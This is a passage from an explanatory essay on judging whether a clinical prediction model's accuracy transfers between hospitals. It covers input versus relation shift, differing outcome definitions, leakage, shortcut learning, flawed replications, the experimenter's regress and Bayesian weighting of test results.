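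The opposite mistake is also possible. Some methods compare contexts by training a model in one and scoring it in the other. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) warns that if the new cases lie outside the range of the training data, the model's errors there can look like a relation shift even when the relation is the same. It proposes a measure that avoids this problem:

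I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X).

Z is the context a case came from, X its inputs and Y its outcome. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right measures input shift, and the second measures relation shift.

This measure can distinguish between two pairs of hospitals that the membership model could not. Hospitals C and D had the same mix of patients but different rates of long stays after surgery, while C and E differed only in their mix. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.59 for both pairs. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, C and D differ by about 0.021 bits, all in the second term, and C and E differ by about 0.025 bits, all in the first. These figures describe differences between hospitals, so they don't show how much accuracy a particular model would lose.

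A split into two parts also fails if B has a kind of patient that A lacks, such as maternity patients, because nobody knows Z₀ for them. An older method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) has a separate term for poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. Its other two terms cover harder examples that were common in training and changes in how the outcome depends on the inputs.

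### Finding the patients behind the drop

A model's average accuracy can change little between hospitals even when its accuracy falls sharply for a few patients. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts unplanned readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but the model could still be much worse for one group of patients, perhaps because the second hospital records a certain disease differently.

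Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, first tests whether input shift or relation shift has raised the loss by more than a tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. People who know the setting choose both limits in advance. If SHIFT finds such a subgroup, it then tests whether a shift in only a few variables could explain the increase. A candidate explanation stays on the list unless the test rejects it. With few patients, the test will reject few candidates, so the list may include variables that had nothing to do with the increase. Singh and colleagues leave a human expert to decide which are the real causes.

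Another way to find the cause is to look separately at patients in the new hospital who resemble those in the development data, as *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) does. In a study that used each of several hospitals in turn as the outside test site, ordinary external validation showed a performance gap at four. When the researchers kept only matched patients, the gap remained more pronounced at one hospital than at the others. They concluded that the model itself might be less reliable there than the original test suggested. At another of the four, errors rose gradually as patients became less like those in the development data, then sharply for the least similar tenth.

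The part of a drop that remains after such checks may not be due to the model alone, because it also includes the effects of any faults in the test and any differences that nobody measured. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests why credit scores have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. It checks whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the drop, then whether input shift does, and attributes the rest to the model's own degradation, though the rest could also have these other causes. The same is true of Hospital B's 0.08, so it doesn't yet refute the claim.

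### Did hospital B measure the same outcome?

B's staff can first run the records of hospital A's 1,000 test patients through their own software. The model should again be right about 840 of them. If it isn't, the software is at fault. Otherwise, the fault could still lie in B's data, which this check doesn't cover.

The developers' conditions required hospitals to count days in the same way but didn't specify the rule. Suppose A counts nights, while B counts calendar days, including the days of admission and discharge. A five-night stay then counts as five days at A and six at B, so it is classed as long only at B.

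Suppose 110 of B's patients stayed exactly five nights, which is a short stay under A's rule. If the model predicted a short stay for 90 of them and a long stay for 20, relabelling removes 90 errors and creates 20. The model is now correct for 770 patients, an accuracy of 0.77. The developers can keep their claim, but they should write A's counting rule into it. They still haven't shown that the expected accuracy at B is at least 0.75, because the 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.80.

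The developers had required the same way of counting before the test, so adding the rule doesn't narrow the claim to rescue it. Without that requirement, the claim would have covered hospitals that count calendar days, and the original result of 0.70 would have refuted it.

If relabelling leaves the accuracy at 0.70, the counting rule did not cause the drop. If B also meets the other conditions, and the checks of the software, the records and A's original score find no errors, the claim fails.

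The testers must relabel every patient, including those the model got right, because rechecking only the errors can raise the score but can't lower it. They should check the counting rule even when the model passes, since a different rule could have raised the score.

The same problem arose with a real model for predicting stays of more than four days after lung surgery. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* reports that one of its two data sources measured the stay from the end of the operation until discharge. The documentation for the other did not give the exact starting point or the rounding rule. The paper adds that discharge criteria and bed management can also change what the same number of days means at different hospitals. The types of operation and the blood-pressure measurements differed too, and the study could not determine how much of the lost accuracy each difference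 caused.

Testers can sometimes rule out a suspected fault by removing it and repeating the test. In *When Validation Fails* (2025), a model for predicting blood pressure had an R² of −0.024 on 1,060 cases from other hospitals. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. To check whether the method for filling in missing inputs was at fault, the researchers built a version that used only inputs available at every site, which left nothing to fill in. Its R² was 0.214 on the original data and −0.115 at the other hospitals, so they concluded that missing inputs were not the main problem.

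That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison is imperfect because the two tests seem to have covered slightly different readings. The second version had a worse R² but a smaller typical error, 17.32 units of pressure instead of 18.69. This can happen only if blood pressure varied less in the second test.

### When the original score was inflated

Part of the drop may also be unrelated to the change of hospital. If hospital A's developers test the model on new patients from A and get 0.76 instead of their original 0.84, the move to hospital B did not cause that part of the drop. The original score was too high, and the developers have to work out why.

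In an older example, *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2021) examined 12 civil-war papers that had tested predictions on held-out data and shared all their code and data. Four had leakage, and only those four claimed that machine learning was better than logistic regression.

In one of the four papers, over 95% of the values in the test set were missing. Its researchers had filled them in using the training and test data together, including the test set's answers. Two other papers reused a dataset that this team had filled in, and split it into training and test cases. The fourth paper's inputs included variables from other datasets that recorded civil wars, which gave the models much of the answer. Without these variables, none of the models did better than predicting that each country's situation would be the same as the year before.

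After the correction, machine learning kept an advantage in only one paper, where its lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.015. Kapoor and Narayanan had to read the code to find the leakage, because neither a re-run nor the written descriptions revealed it.

The two papers that reused the filled-in data inherited the first paper's leakage, so they did not independently confirm its finding, though they appeared to. A second dataset is a useful check on the original score only if its preparation does not repeat the original mistake.

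### An X-ray model that recognised hospitals

A score can be free of leakage and still depend on something the claim treats as irrelevant. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of the images from the other. Ranking the images only by hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861, and a network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly.

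The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospital systems it was trained on, but 0.815 on images from a third. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training systems caused the drop, the team selected training images to control those rates. When the rates were equal, the network performed about as well on images from the third system as on those from the training systems. When one rate was ten times the other, its score improved on images from the training systems but not on images from the third.

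The team changed the rates and observed the effect, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between the network's predictions and the source of the image. The original score was sound for the two training systems, but it partly measured how well the network recognised hospitals. The failure therefore counts against the claim that the network would detect pneumonia equally well at other hospitals.

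### How much of the ImageNet drop came from the copy

In another older case, models scored 11% to 14% lower on the ImageNet test set recreated in 2019 but kept their ranking. Here, much of the drop came from the test. Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new photographs as easy to recognise as the old ones. They showed each photograph to several online workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that it belonged to its class. They then chose new photographs whose frequencies matched those of the old ones.

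*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a bias in this procedure. A frequency based on only a few workers is noisy, so photographs with the same measured frequency can be less clear, on average, in one collection than in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of workers would select a clear photograph and 50% would select an ambiguous one. If 80% of the old photographs are clear, an old photograph selected by eight of ten workers has a 95% chance of being clear. If only 40% of the candidates for the new test set are clear, a candidate selected by eight of ten workers has only a 75% chance. Matching the measured frequencies would then make the new test set harder than the old one.

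Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias. They estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 percentage points of an 11.7-point drop, or about 31%, remained unexplained. With a tolerance of 3%, it is therefore no longer clear that the scores failed to transfer.

This correction only helps a claim about photographs that people find equally easy to recognise. Someone who claimed the same accuracy for any ordinary photograph of these objects could not blame the test for including harder ones.

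### The experimenter's regress

After a failure, both sides can use their opinion of the claim to judge the test. Hospital A's developers might reason that the model is robust, so B must have tested it badly, while B's staff might reason that their test was sound, so the model isn't robust. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2018) calls this problem the experimenter's regress. Experiments depend on skills that nobody can write down completely, so the only reliable sign that an experiment was done properly is that it gave the right result. Scientists don't have that sign when they disagree about what the right result is.

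Collins developed the idea by studying the search for gravitational waves, tiny disturbances predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Joseph Weber claimed in 1969 to have detected about seven signals a day from the vibrations of a large aluminium bar. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and even his critics found fault with five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* states that when results conflict in this way, either the experiments really disagree about the hypothesis or the second was not a proper replication of the first.

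The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists have rational ways to check a test, such as testing the instruments and eliminating sources of error. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), he sums up the view he opposes as a circle in which a correct outcome comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. Independent checks would break this circle by letting scientists judge the apparatus without already knowing the correct outcome.

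Some of Weber's critics tried this by sending electrical pulses of known strength into their detectors. The results suggested their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Collins objected that this calibration assumes the pulse affects the bar in much the same way as a gravitational wave would. Another researcher had questioned that assumption, because the pulse acted on one end of the bar and a wave would act on all of it. Running A's patients through B's software has the same limitation, because it tests the software but not how B's staff fill in their forms.

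Collins concluded that calibration helps only by limiting how scientists can interpret the results, writing that it is "the control on interpretation which breaks the circle". Fixing forecasts and similarity criteria beforehand limits interpretation in the same way. Hospital A's developers predicted a score between 0.74 and 0.82, so they can't later describe 0.70 as roughly what they expected. They set no condition on discharge arrangements, so they can't exclude B for having no rehabilitation places. B's staff can't reject the model because its score fell from 0.84 to 0.77, since they knew that the claim allowed this.

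Research on the Mozart effect, the supposed benefit of Mozart's music for some mental abilities, shows what can happen without such limits. When later studies found no benefit for spatial abilities, Rauscher, who had first reported the effect, replied that it applied only to spatio-temporal tasks, while the later studies had tested spatial recognition. The philosopher Uljana Feest, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees this as progress because the failures exposed an unstated assumption that others could then test. She is right that failures can do this, but if the original claim was about spatial abilities in general, the new studies refuted it, and the claim about spatio-temporal tasks needed its own test.

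Fixed criteria limit the regress but do not remove it. The developers did not foresee that two hospitals could count days differently, and someone still had to decide what "in the same way" meant. Both sides must also accept the criteria. On a Cardiff University page about his fieldwork, Collins denies having argued that replication is impossible or that Weber's critics behaved irrationally.

The regress is also weaker for hospital A's model than it was for Weber's detector, because hospital B can check when each patient went home even if the model doesn't work. Nobody could check whether gravitational waves had reached the Earth without a working detector. The problem returns when the correct answer is in dispute, as when people disagree about which articles are misinformation. The regress differs from the extrapolator's circle, which concerns what people must know about a new context before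 they rely on a result there.

### How much a result should change belief

Similarity also affects how much a pass or failure should count. Suppose that before the test we think a claim is equally likely to be robust or not. The pass rates in this table are illustrative inputs, not estimates from data:

| Context | Robust claims that pass | Other claims that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
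|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 95% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Distant | 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 |

The last two columns follow from Bayes's theorem. For a pass in the near context,

P(robust | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.61.

For a failure, we replace the pass rates with the failure rates, 0.05 and 0.40, which gives 0.11.

A pass in the distant context is stronger evidence that a claim is robust, because claims that aren't robust seldom pass there. Robust claims rarely fail in the near context, so a failure there is stronger evidence against robustness.

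The calculation also shows why the testers must judge similarity before they see the result. If the model fails at hospital B and the developers then reclassify B as a distant context, their belief in the claim rises from 0.11 to 0.31, although they have learned nothing new about the model.

A failure is also weaker evidence when the test might be faulty. Suppose one test in five is faulty, and a faulty test always produces a failure. In the near context, robust claims then fail 24% of the time and other claims 52%, so a failure reduces belief to 0.32 instead of 0.11. A pass still raises it to 0.61, because a faulty test never produces a pass. How much the failure should count therefore depends on what a check of B's software and counting rule finds. If faulty tests could also produce passes, for example through leakage, passes would be weaker evidence as well.

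Earp and Trafimow use the same mathematics to show how failures accumulate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In their example, a researcher's admirer initially thinks a result is 50 times more likely to be true than false. Each failed replication multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probability of failure if the result is true to the probability of failure if it is false. If that ratio is 0.5 for the first failure, the odds fall from 50 to 25. After ten failures with ratios between 0.5 and 0.8, the odds are 0.54, which is a probability of about 35%.

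Using the illustrative rates above, the ratio is 0.125 for a failure in a near context and about 0.44 for one in a distant context. An admirer who starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favor of the claim would need two near failures, or five distant ones, to think it more likely false than true. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If five hospitals all use the same faulty software, their five failures provide little more evidence than one.

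### Explaining a pass

A pass also needs an explanation. *Replicability of Experiment*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that no general rule determines how much a successful or failed replication counts, because this depends on background facts about each case. When laboratories around the world found the bacterium *H. pylori* in patients with stomach inflammation and ulcers, they showed that the finding wasn't due to something peculiar to the first laboratory. But sceptics are not persuaded by repeated trials in which patients seemed to benefit from other people's prayers, since they see no way for prayer to have that effect. Repeating such a trial can rule out some other causes of the result, but it doesn't directly test whether prayer could produce it.

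For a clinical model, a pass may show only that doctors behave alike in both places. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) concerns models that rely on signs of what clinicians have already recognised. For example, a model might predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from a doctor's order for sepsis tests. The model could then pass at every hospital where doctors order those tests, even if its warnings come too late to help. This need not involve leakage in the usual sense, because the test order is on record before the prediction. The model's performance should instead be measured using only information from before the doctor suspected anything.

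Hospital A's model could have the same problem even though it uses only information recorded on admission. If the admission form includes the doctor's own estimate of how long the patient will stay, the model may largely repeat that estimate. B could then get an accuracy of 0.77 from a model that gives its staff little new information. To check this, the testers can score the doctors' estimates on the same 1,000 patients and compare them with the model's predictions.
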